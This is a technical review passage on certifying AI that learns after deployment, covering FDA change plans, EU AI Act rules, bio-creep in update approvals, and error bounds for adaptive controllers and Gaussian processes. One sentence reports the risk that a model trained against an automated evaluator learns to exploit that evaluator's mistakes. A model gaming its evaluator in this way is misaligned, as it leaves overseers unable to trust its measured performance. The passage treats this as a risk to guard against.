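Few manufacturers have used the option. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 had a change plan. The researchers looked for a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users, and found all four for 72% of the plans. Eglovitch does not break the figures down by type of device or by whether updates are automatic or manual. For AI devices in general, *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 FDA authorisations up to June 2026, of which 76% went through the agency's radiology panel.

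Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, provides an example of an update under a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the FDA authorised the plan together with the original, locked device. The manufacturer later retrained the model, keeping each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The manufacturer also had to confirm, before deployment, that the new version was no worse than the previous one in subgroups of patients.

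When a regulator approves changes in advance, the deployed model is still frozen, but the manufacturer can replace it faster. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) say in *AEGIS* that AI devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation, and that even changes within an approved scope need controlled validation. The FDA's willingness to consider automatic changes therefore does not show that it has approved medical devices whose models keep learning while they treat patients. Automatic release also differs from learning on the device, because a manufacturer could automate retraining and testing on its own servers and send every hospital the same frozen model.

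### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, explicitly mentions systems that continue to learn. Its main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. Aircraft fall mostly under separate aviation rules.

Article 15(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system that keeps learning in service to eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and to take measures against any feedback loops that remain. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment. A model flags 80 of them, and treatment prevents the disease in 40 of those. The hospital's records now show 60 cases, of which the model flagged 40, and 40 apparent false alarms. The model's sensitivity appears to be 67%, although it is actually 80%, and retraining on these records would train it not to flag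 patients like those whose sepsis was prevented. The provider needs some way of estimating what would have happened without the alarm, because more data of the same kind would not help.

Under Article 43(4), a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether it meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23) also excludes changes that the provider planned in that assessment, so a provider can use the same route for ordinary updates.

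*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. A provider could write "the weights may change as long as sensitivity stays above 80%" or list every permitted training procedure, and both might count as determined in advance. Sources also disagree on how the European and American schemes compare. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) describes a workflow common to both, in which an approved change plan allows later adaptation. Afdideh and colleagues say that no EU instrument yet provides an equivalent of the FDA's plans.

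Medical devices must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has no such exception. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes a proposal to add change plans to the regulation. The article notes that the plans would help only with changes a manufacturer can foresee when it applies, and that the cost of reassessment currently leads many manufacturers to keep their models static.

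None of this has been tested in practice, because the EU has postponed the relevant duties. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law firm VdA says the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 15 (section 2). The delay does not formally cover Article 43 (section 5), but that article has little to apply to until the section 1 rules that determine which systems are high-risk take effect.

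### How updates can pass every test and still get worse

A plan might allow an update if it is not much worse than the version it replaces. Some tolerance is unavoidable, since no test can show that two versions are exactly equal, and a change may improve one measure while slightly worsening another. But small losses can add up over successive updates. Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep when it arises in trials that compare each new drug with the last one approved.

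Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied how bio-creep could affect AI devices. They call an update acceptable if it is better on at least one measure and no more than a margin $\epsilon$ worse on any other. With a margin of five percentage points, every step in the following sequence is acceptable.

| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable compared with the previous version? | Acceptable compared with the original? |
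|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.00% | 80.00% | | |
| Update 1 | 77.50% | 81.25% | Yes | Yes |
| Update 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% | Yes | No, worse on both |
| Update 3 | 76.25% | 80.00% | Yes | No, better on neither |
| Update 4 | 77.50% | 77.50% | Yes | No, worse on both |

After 16 updates, both measures are down to 70%. The decline comes from the choice of comparison. Larger samples would not prevent it, because every test result was correct.

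Repeated submissions also raise the chance that an unacceptable version passes by luck. If a manufacturer submits 20 such versions, each with a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 64%. This risk is greater for software than for drugs, because a company can produce a new version every month and adjust each one after seeing how the last one performed.

Feng and colleagues simulated manufacturers that propose a new version at every time step, running each scenario 50 times. In one scenario, the versions deteriorate over 200 steps in the pattern shown in the table, with at least 200 new patients to test on at each step. In another, the versions improve for 15 steps, then switch between getting worse and getting better every ten steps, for 100 steps in total. In a third, the developer retrains the same simple model on growing data for 40 steps, which normally improves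 it. The next table shows sensitivity under six approval rules. The results for specificity were similar.

| Approval rule | Steady deterioration, at the end | Ups and downs, at the end | Growing data, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
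| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Limit the number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| Limit bad approvals relative to improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

In the first scenario, when each update was compared with the last approved version, the model had lost seven points after about nine approved updates. Comparing updates with the original model prevented this loss but worked badly in the second scenario. The original model was weak in that case, so almost any update beat it, and the rule kept replacing good versions with worse ones.

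### Rules that limit bad approvals

Feng and colleagues propose the last two rules in the table. Under both, an approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it. Update 2 would fail under this definition because the original is better on both measures.

To limit the number of bad approvals, the procedure tests each candidate against the earlier versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. Because of this order, it can run every comparison at the same error rate without the risks adding up. The candidates share an error budget, which in the simulations capped the expected number of bad approvals at 0.2 in any window of 15 time steps. Shared equally, that allows each candidate an error rate of about 1.3%, instead of the 5% that the simpler rules used. If the manufacturer proposes one version a month, the budget allows at most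 about one bad approval every six years on average.

The other rule lets the manufacturer earn more budget by showing that a version is better than the last proven improvement on every measure. The manufacturer earns none for ordinary approvals, because it could otherwise collect budget by alternating between two versions that are acceptable replacements for each other.

Feng and colleagues conclude that these rules prevent bio-creep without much loss of useful updates, but the last column of the table suggests a greater loss. Although the cautious rules reached nearly the same final accuracy as approving everything, their average sensitivity over the run was almost ten points lower because good versions waited longer for approval. During that wait, the system would have missed disease in some patients. Approving everything did better on this measure only because the new versions were usually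 improvements.

The rules also depend on a stable patient population. In a simulation where the ranking of the versions changed over time, bad versions looked better at certain moments and passed. Final sensitivity was 63%, compared with 77% for the device that never changed. This is a problem because changing conditions are the main reason to update a model in service. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem and confirms that the earlier error control works only if the data follow the same distribution throughout.

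Feng and colleagues accept that no fully automatic rule can both control errors indefinitely and approve good changes quickly, and suggest that experts review the device thoroughly every couple of years. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) develops a theory of error control for an AI analyst that changes while it judges a series of studies. It also lets the analyst pass a study to a human expert.

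The FDA's advice deals with part of the problem. According to Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the December 2024 text, testing should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. With a five-point margin, the comparison with the original keeps the device from falling more than five points below its starting level, but it does not protect improvements. Suppose updates have raised sensitivity from 70% to 90%. The next versions could score 86%, 82%, 78% and 74%, each within five points of the last and still better than the original. Feng and colleagues' definition would block the second of these, because it is more than five points below the best approved version. The FDA leaves the acceptance criteria to each plan, so a manufacturer can include that stricter comparison but does not have to.

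The same decline could occur from one product to the next. About 96% of authorised AI devices reached the US market by a route in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the manufacturer must by law compare its own device with the version that preceded any changes under the plan. A competitor therefore cannot use a version whose performance has declined as its standard, at least until the FDA has cleared that version in a later submission.

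### Safety cases and certification during operation

Researchers have proposed going further and keeping the evidence up to date while the system runs. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) describes one way to do this. A safety case, another name for an assurance case, rests on assumptions about how the system will operate. In a dynamic safety case, engineers link those assumptions to measurements taken in service. When a measurement contradicts an assumption, every claim that depends on that assumption is flagged.

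The safety filter in the previous section, for example, assumed that no disturbance exceeds 0.1. If service data showed a disturbance of 0.4, the link would mark the filter's safety guarantee as unsupported, and somebody would have to restrict the system or repair the argument. The warning comes after the assumption has failed, so it helps most when the first violation is harmless. Denney and colleagues illustrated the idea with an aviation example. Updating the argument between missions, as Asaadi and colleagues prefer, would give people time to examine it.

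Rushby's *Just-in-Time Certification* (2007) proposes, as a direction for research, moving some of the analysis that normally precedes certification into operation. A system would have to verify each adapted version of itself before using it. This is plausible for a linear controller with a few gains, because a computer can check its stability in a fraction of a second. For a neural network, it would mean repeating a calculation such as Berin-Costain and colleagues' verified error bound after every update. The verification program would also have to be certified to the same level as the function it protects, and it could check only properties that engineers had managed to specify.

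Schemes that monitor and retrain a model, then decide whether to release the new version, have progressed further, at least on stored data. Afdideh and colleagues built one called AEGIS and tried it on a sepsis prediction model. After each retraining, AEGIS tests the new version on the same 4,067 patients and checks whether the incoming data have changed. It then approves the version, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians for review or rejects it. A separate alarm signals problems with the version already in use. The table shows part of an eleven-step trial.

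| Step | What the researchers fed in | Sensitivity of the new version | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First training data | 72.3% | Approve |
| 1 to 5 | More patients from the same hospital | 74.2% to 75.3% | Approve |
| 6 | Patients from another hospital | 80.9% | Approve with conditions |
| 7 | Training data contaminated with data from another site | 70.2% | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with extremely distorted measurements | 69.7% | Approve, with alarm |
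| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 42.8% | Reject, with alarm |

The researchers constructed steps 6 to 10 to trigger particular decisions, so the trial mainly shows that the decision logic works as they intended. However, AEGIS's approval of the version in step 8 seems inconsistent with that logic. AEGIS sent the step 7 version for review because its sensitivity was 2.1 points below the fixed reference of 72.3%, more than the tolerance of 1.5 points. The step 8 version was 2.6 points below the reference. On the reported numbers, AEGIS should have sent both for review based on the fixed reference alone.

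Afdideh and colleagues also tested the drift detector on real differences between data from two hospitals. With batches of 500 patients, it flagged every batch from the other hospital and raised no false alarms. But it checks only whether the inputs have changed, so it might miss a change in the risk associated with the same inputs, the kind of change that caused errors in the kidney models described earlier. AEGIS has also run on a brain-tumour imaging task with real differences between groups of scans. The researchers call the work a proof of concept, with thresholds chosen for illustration, and AEGIS has not controlled the release of models used to treat patients.

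Software that decides which versions to release needs its own evidence. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses the case in which one language model selects changes to another. It reports that the FDA, in its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, asks how to evaluate such a supervising program but does not say what evidence the selected changes need. The article proposes that people evaluate these changes independently, because a model trained to score well with an automated evaluator may learn to exploit the evaluator's mistakes.

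### From manufacturers' updates to learning on the device

Approving a procedure also means relying on how it produces new versions. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) argues that any accuracy declared for a retrained system has to describe the training recipe, because the measured accuracy of one version does not describe the next. Neither the EU nor the US rules explicitly require information on how often a recipe fails.

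That failure rate matters even with a good test. Suppose one retraining in ten produces an unsafe model, and the test catches 95% of the unsafe models. One retraining in 200 then leads to the release of an unsafe model. A manufacturer that retrains every month would release one about every 17 years, but a device that retrained itself every hour at the same rates would do so about every eight days. The device might replace the unsafe model an hour later, but if it controls a ventilator, the patient could be harmed within that hour.

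A device that learns by itself probably could not keep those rates anyway, because it would lack test data. Showing that a sensitivity of about 80% has not fallen by five points takes roughly 800 patients with a confirmed diagnosis for each version, assuming a 5% error rate and an 80% chance of passing an equally good version. Testing both versions on the same patients reduces the number, but a hospital that confirms two cases a day would need more than a year to collect 800. A manufacturer can pool data from many hospitals, but a device that adapts to one hospital needs evidence from that hospital.

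Reusing an old test set saves time but weakens the evidence. Suppose a developer tests 50 versions, each with a true sensitivity of 80%, on the same 1,000 diseased patients. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the highest-scoring version will appear to have a sensitivity of almost 83%. Related versions make many of the same errors, so the effect would be smaller, but a procedure that keeps choosing the highest-scoring version will still overestimate the performance of the versions it releases. Feng and colleagues avoid this by testing each version only on data collected after the developer has proposed it.

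The guardrails suggested by the FDA could make it possible to approve changes to some devices in advance. Suppose a device in service can change only the risk score at which its alarm sounds, and only between 0.3 and 0.5. Raising this threshold can never increase sensitivity or reduce specificity. For a given patient population, sensitivity is therefore lowest at 0.5 and specificity is lowest at 0.3, and the manufacturer can measure both before approval. The device could then adjust its threshold every minute without a new test. Changing the weights of a neural network has no such consistent effect, so testing the two ends of a permitted range does not reliably show how the network will perform at the settings in between.

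## Which guarantees flexible learners lack

Authorities can accept a Kalman filter because engineers can calculate, before the first flight, how its error will behave. Flexible learners can fit effects that nobody has an equation for, such as the airflow around a drone in gusty wind, but they have only some of the filter's guarantees. The table compares three ways of letting them adapt in service.

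| Guarantee of the Kalman filter | Adapting only a network's last layer | Gaussian process | Training a whole network online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error bound | Proved, but its size depends on how well the frozen layers fit | Holds with a chosen probability, if engineers know a limit on the unknown function's norm | Proved under assumptions about the ideal weights, and often loose |
| Convergence | To a bounded error, and to the right coefficients only with informative data | Where data accumulate, under the same condition | To a bounded error, under the same assumptions |
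| Stated uncertainty | A covariance, valid if the frozen layers and the noise model are right | A variance, which needs scaling by the unknown norm | Usually none |
| Stability in a control loop | Proved for some controllers | Needs a separate robust controller | Proved for some controllers |
| Fixed computation | Yes | No, unless the designer limits the stored data | For the update, but not for checking the result |
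| Analysis before operation | Partly | Partly | Hardly any |

### Adapting only the last layer

In most networks, the last layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, which engineers call features. If they freeze everything except the last layer, the prediction is linear in the weights that still change, so the arithmetic of the Kalman filter applies again.

O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, did this on a drone. They model the force of the wind as $\phi(x)\,a$, where $x$ is the drone's own motion, $\phi$ a frozen network and $a$ a list of 12 coefficients that depend on the wind. They trained the network on 12 minutes of flight in six constant winds of up to 6.1 metres per second. In flight, only the estimate $\hat a$ changes:

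$$\frac{d\hat a}{dt} = -\lambda \hat a + P\phi^T R^{-1}(y - \phi\hat a) + P\phi^T s, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = -2\lambda P + Q - P\phi^T R^{-1}\phi P.$$

Here $y$ is the measured force and $s$ combines the errors in position and velocity. The middle term of the first equation is a gain times an innovation. Without the term in $s$, the equations have the form of a Kalman–Bucy filter, the continuous-time version of the Kalman filter. O'Connell and colleagues added the $s$ term because naively combining the estimator and the controller can lead to instability.

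The constant $\lambda$ prevents covariance wind-up. For a single coefficient with $\lambda = 0.1$, $Q = 1.2$ and $R = 1$, informative data ($\phi = 1$) keep $P$ at 1. If the data stop being informative ($\phi = 0$), $P$ rises to 6 and stays there, whereas exponential forgetting would let it grow without limit. But $\lambda$ also pulls the estimate towards zero. With informative data and no tracking term, the estimate settles at 91% of the true coefficient.

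O'Connell and colleagues prove that the position error $\tilde q$ shrinks exponentially until

$$\|\tilde q\| \le \sup_t \Bigl[\, C_1\|d\| + C_2\|\epsilon\| + C_3\bigl(\lambda\|a\| + \|\dot a\|\bigr) \Bigr].$$

The noise $\epsilon$ and the speed $\dot a$ at which the wind changes have counterparts in any tracking problem. The new quantity is $d$, the part of the force that no choice of coefficients can reproduce. O'Connell and colleagues also prove that, for smooth enough forces, a large enough network can make $d$ as small as desired, but the proof does not establish how small $d$ is for the network they trained. Bounding $d$ would require knowing the true force in every wind and attitude, which would leave little need to learn it.

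Flight tests give some indication, and the table shows their mean tracking error in centimetres. INDI, a rival method, estimates the disturbing force directly from measured acceleration, without learned features.

| Wind (m/s) | Neural-Fly | INDI | L1 adaptive control | Neural-Fly's update rule without learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| 4.2 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
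| 8.5 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 11.1 | 6.9 |
| 12.1 | 8.7 | 10.1 | 21.3 | 11.2 |
| Varying, 6.1 to 10.9 | 6.9 | 10.3 | 11.6 | 12.1 |

Neural-Fly's lead over INDI fell from 54% in still air to 14% at twice the highest wind speed in the training data. A growing $d$ would explain this drop, though the lead was still 33% in the varying wind, which was also outside the training range.

Later work keeps the division between frozen features and adapting coefficients. *Online Adaptation of Terrain-Aware Dynamics for Planning in Unstructured Environments* (2025) applies it to terrain. The learned functions stay fixed, and the robot identifies their coefficients on site. For drones with robotic arms, Ujjawal, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Structure, Adapt on the Fly*, freeze a much larger network and run recursive least squares on its features. When the average innovation exceeds a threshold, their algorithm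 resets the covariance to a large value to learn a new payload quickly. They accept that the reset gives up the strict optimality of recursive least squares.

Yadav, Ujjawal and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Coupled and Regime-Dependent Dynamics for Aerial Manipulation*, are unusually explicit about what they have proved. Their coefficients follow a Kalman update, and the covariance always stays valid. The error of each one-step prediction is at most

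$$c_z\,\|\theta^* - \hat\theta\| + \bar\xi + |\varepsilon|,$$

where $c_z$ limits the size of the features, $\theta^*$ is the best set of coefficients for the present conditions, $\bar\xi$ limits what the features cannot represent, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. They do not claim that $\hat\theta$ converges after arbitrary changes, that the control loop is stable, or that the algorithm will notice a change within a given time. They measured that last property by releasing payloads in flight, ten times for each weight.

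| Payload released | Detected within half a second | Median delay | Trials with a false alarm before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 g | 60% | 140 ms | 10% |
| 300 g | 70% | 120 ms | 0% |
| 400 g | 100% | 80 ms | 20% |
| 500 g | 100% | 60 ms | 10% |

The drone's nominal mass is 2.2 kilograms, so 200 grams is a change of about 9%. After a missed release, the filter still adapts, but with the small gain it had before. Even the perfect scores are weak evidence for certification, because ten detections in ten trials are compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26% (at 95% confidence).

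The learned features may also be unnecessary. Dao and Le (2026) simulated a neural adaptive controller in *Actuator-Lag-Aligned Composite Learning for Adaptive Quadrotor Control*. Its average tracking error was about 46 millimetres, compared with 72 for the best comparable controller without a network. When they removed the neurons, the error changed by less than a millimetre. Nearly all the benefit came from passing the commanded thrust through a simple model of the motors' delay before comparing it with the drone's motion. A plain linear learner would have done almost as well, and its parameters are easier to explain to a certification authority. Their theorem on bounded errors also assumes that the designer knows the drone's mass and inertia, and they have no stability proof for the complete controller.

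Where the features do help, this method still allows one strong guarantee without assumptions about the data. If the designer clips each of 12 features to between −1 and 1, and each coefficient to between −0.5 and 0.5 newtons, the learned correction can never exceed 6 newtons in any direction, less than a quarter of the weight of O'Connell and colleagues' drone. An engineer can check before the first flight that the controller tolerates any error of that size.

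### Gaussian processes and the norm nobody knows

To build a Gaussian process model, the designer chooses a kernel $k(x, x')$, which specifies how closely the unknown function's values at two inputs are related. After $t$ measurements, the model gives a prediction $\mu_t(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t(x)$ at every input. The formula for $\sigma_t$ uses the measurement locations but not the measured values, so engineers can compute $\sigma_t$ in advance for a planned set of measurements, much as they can a Kalman filter's covariance.

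Turning $\sigma_t$ into an error bound is harder. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, explain that all the common bounds have the form

$$|f(x) - \mu_t(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_t(x) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } t, \text{ with probability at least } 1-\delta.$$

One good choice of the factor is

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\Bigl(I + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}K_t\Bigr) + 2\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\,.$$

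$R$ limits the noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the designer assumes, and $K_t$ contains the kernel's values for all pairs of measured inputs. An engineer can work out everything except $B$, which must be at least the norm $\|f\|_k$. The norm grows if the function is large or varies quickly compared with the kernel.

One noise-free measurement shows why the bound requires a limit on the function's norm. With the common kernel $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$ and the measurement $f(0) = 0$, the prediction at $x = 1$ is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.8. A function with norm 1 can differ from that prediction by at most 0.8, but one with norm 10 can differ by 8, and both fit the measurement perfectly. More measurements narrow the gaps where a sharp peak could go undetected, but no finite number closes them.

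Engineers often know the largest force on an aircraft, or how quickly that force changes with speed. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), there is currently no way to derive a bound on the norm from such knowledge. Published implementations have therefore often set $\beta_t$ to a constant such as 2, 3 or 4.

Fiedler and colleagues tested the consequences on SafeOpt, an algorithm that tunes a system by trying only settings it classifies as safe. They ran it 10,000 times on the same test function. When using the formula, they allowed a failure probability of 1%, or about 100 failed runs.

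| Choice of $\beta_t$ | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Formula with the true norm | 0 |
| Formula with the norm wrongly set to 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Constant factor of 2 | 2,862 |

In another test, of 100 functions, the bound with a factor of 2 failed for 27% of the data sets on average. The standard deviation across functions was 39 percentage points, so the bound must have held almost always for some functions and failed most of the time for others. A designer who tries the factor on only a few familiar functions could easily conclude that it is safe.

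Guessing a high value for the norm doesn't solve the problem either. *PACSBO* (2024) warns that it makes the algorithm overly conservative, and Fiedler and colleagues point out that a very high guess can stop the algorithm from exploring at all. Nobody can say what counts as high, because the norm has no everyday interpretation.

Some researchers try to estimate the norm from data. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) compares the unknown function with randomly generated ones to obtain an upper limit that probably holds for its norm, but assumes that the norms of all these functions, including the unknown one, come independently from the same distribution. The unknown function must therefore be typical of the generated ones, which is hard to justify for a damaged wing.

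Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, estimate the norm from a trend instead. The smoothest function through the data has a norm no larger than the true function's, and its norm rises as the samples get closer together. If the squared norm is 84, 96 and 99 at spacings of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, it fits the curve $100 - 100h^2$, where $h$ is the spacing. Extending the curve to zero spacing gives a squared norm of 100, so the estimated norm is 10. Wenzel and colleagues derive the shape of the curve from theory, a basis that earlier estimates of this kind lacked. But the method needs noise-free samples that are safe to take, and the function must be somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. These conditions are easier to meet when approximating an existing controller on a computer than when learning in flight.

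Fiedler and colleagues replace the norm with a limit $L$ on how steeply the function can change and a limit $E$ on the noise. If a setting scores 5 above the safety threshold, with $L = 3$ and $E = 0.5$, then every setting within $(5 - 0.5)/3 = 1.5$ units is certainly safe. The Gaussian process only chooses which safe setting to try next, so its errors cannot cause a violation. The method is therefore a small safety check around a learner, and its safety depends on a slope limit that an engineer can justify.

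Gaussian processes also lack a guarantee of bounded computation. At 50 measurements per second, an hour of flight gives 180,000 points and a matrix $K_t$ with 32 billion entries, which takes about 260 gigabytes in double precision. To limit this growth, a designer can keep only some of the points or replace the kernel with a fixed list of features, which again means adapting a last layer.

### Training a whole network in flight

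Real drones already use neural networks that learn during flight. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) trains a correction to the physical model on a sliding window of recent flight data. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) reports better tracking than a non-adaptive controller on a quadrotor with 35% extra payload.

Some flexible learners also have stability proofs. *Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for All-Layer DNN-Based Adaptive Control with Stability Guarantees* (He, Choudhary and Shi, 2024) presents a controller that adapts every layer of its neural network in flight, and proves that the tracking error shrinks exponentially to a bounded value. The paper reports tracking errors 19% to 39% lower than with other controllers in strong, changing wind. The proof treats the network's output as linear in its weights plus a bounded remainder,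 which increases the final error. To keep the remainder small, the method trains the network beforehand so that the starting weights lie close to the ideal weights for every wind in the training data. Nobody knows how far the starting weights are from the ideal weights for a wind outside the training data.

Patil (2026), in *Neural ODEs Meet Concurrent Learning*, proves a bound on the error in the weights. The learning rule keeps the length of the weight vector below roughly a chosen limit $\bar\theta$. The theorem's constants imply that, without informative data, the bound on the final error always exceeds $2\bar\theta$. Two vectors no longer than $\bar\theta$ are at most $2\bar\theta$ apart, so the theorem then guarantees practically nothing beyond the designer's limit. Patil acknowledges this and notes that no learning rule could do better without informative data. Persistence of excitation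 gives a tighter bound. The proof also assumes that a separate input keeps the system's motion bounded, so it does not show that a controller using the learned model would be stable.

Neither proof rules out forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while it learns a new one. This can happen with only two weights. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. During landing, the inputs are $(1, 0)$ and the right answer is 1. In cruise, they are $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the right answer is 0. The weights $(1, -0.75)$ get both right. The next table shows what happens if the weights start at zero and the usual gradient rule trains the model on one phase until its answer is right, then on the other.

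| Training | Prediction for landing (should be 1) | Prediction for cruise (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Landing, then cruise | 0.64 | 0 |
| Cruise, then landing | 1 | 0.6 |
| Recursive least squares, either order | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, the landing prediction fell by a third without any new landing measurements. Training on the same data in the opposite order produced a different model. Ten flights can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, so aircraft that learned from the same ten flights could behave differently.

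Recursive least squares avoids losing what it learned from earlier data because its covariance matrix records which combinations of weights those data determined. For a network with a million weights, that matrix would have a trillion entries and take up about 4 terabytes. Storing old measurements and training on them again takes less memory, but the designer then has to decide which flights' data to keep.

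A network can also lose the ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the two-thousandth, about as good as a linear model. One cause is that some neurons end up outputting zero for every input, after which the gradient rule no longer changes them. A Kalman filter without process noise also stops learning, but engineers can see that in its table of gains before the flight. Dohare and colleagues propose resetting a few little-used neurons at random from time to time. This works in their experiments, but a certification engineer would then have to account for random changes to the controller in flight.

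Corrupted data cause a further difficulty. A sliding window can feed the same faulty reading to the network many times before dropping it, and the reading's effect on the weights remains afterwards. Later measurements correct the predictions for the aircraft's current flight conditions, but damage to the predictions for other conditions can stay hidden until the aircraft meets them.

### The cost of checking every version

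An authority that wanted evidence about each version of a learning network would need it very quickly. In *Fast Online Adaptive Neural MPC via Meta-Learning* (2025), the network updates about twice a second, which amounts to about 7,200 versions in an hour's flight. The rest of the controller runs at over 250 steps per second, so the updates are already the slowest part of the system, even without checks on each new version.

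In *Real-Time Disturbance-Aware Koopman Model Predictive Control for Quadrotors in Spatially Varying Winds* (2026), the drone learns a correction for the wake it is flying through and validates the correction before using it. The whole process takes a median of 6.74 seconds, including 1.77 seconds for validation, and the controller keeps using the old model in the meantime. This design is sensible for wind that changes slowly, but it is far too slow to handle the loss of a control surface. Validating a correction also does not prove how the aircraft will behave with it.

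Proving a property of a neural network can take a very long time. In the widely used ReLU networks, each neuron is either on or off, and an exact verification may have to consider every combination. Fifty neurons that could be in either state allow about $10^{15}$ combinations. Verification programs rule out most of these early, but nobody can guarantee in advance how long a proof will take, so a flight computer cannot rely on finishing one before the next update.

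Engineers could instead verify a whole range of weights once, before the flight, but this works only for small ranges. In a layer with 100 inputs of up to 1 in size, letting each weight move by 0.01 can change an output by 1, as much as the largest input. Weight changes in the next layer then add to the effect of these shifted inputs. The equivalent calculation for a last layer is a single sum, so its 6-newton limit was easy to obtain.

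### Guarantees about averages

Online learning has a large theory of its own, which makes few assumptions about the data. Its usual measure is regret, the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed parameters in hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\theta_t) - \min_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\theta).$$

If every loss $\ell_t$ is convex with slope at most $G$, and any two permitted parameter settings are at most $D$ apart, then gradient learning with a suitable step size has regret at most $DG\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The average regret per step therefore falls towards zero as $T$ grows. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the losses.

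With $DG = 1$, the regret over a million steps, or about five and a half hours at 50 steps per second, is at most 1,000, an average of 0.001 per step. But the theorem does not restrict when the losses occur, so the whole 1,000 could fall in 1,000 consecutive steps, with the learner performing as badly as possible for 20 seconds. That could be enough to crash an aircraft on approach. A Kalman filter's variance is also an average, but over the possible noise at a single moment, so it applies to those 20 seconds as much as to any others.

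A learner can also have low regret and still perform poorly if no fixed parameters suit the whole flight, because regret only compares it with the best fixed parameters. The convexity condition usually doesn't hold for neural networks.

Adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts its error margin after every prediction, has a similar limitation. Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced the method in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Let $\alpha$ be the error rate that the designer wants, and let $e_t$ be 1 if the true value falls outside the margin at step $t$ and 0 if not. The method computes each margin as if the permitted error rate were $\alpha_t$, and then updates it:

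$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t).$$

An error lowers $\alpha_t$ and so widens the next margin. Adding up the updates gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(e_t - \alpha) = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma}.$$

If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the margin becomes infinite and no error is possible. If it rises above 1, the margin vanishes and an error is certain. So $\alpha_t$ can never leave the range from $-\gamma$ to $1+\gamma$, and

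$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

This proof requires no assumptions about the data. With $\alpha = \alpha_1 = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.005$ and ten predictions per second, the error rate after an hour must lie between about 0.45% and 1.55%, even if the aircraft has been damaged or the predictions are useless.

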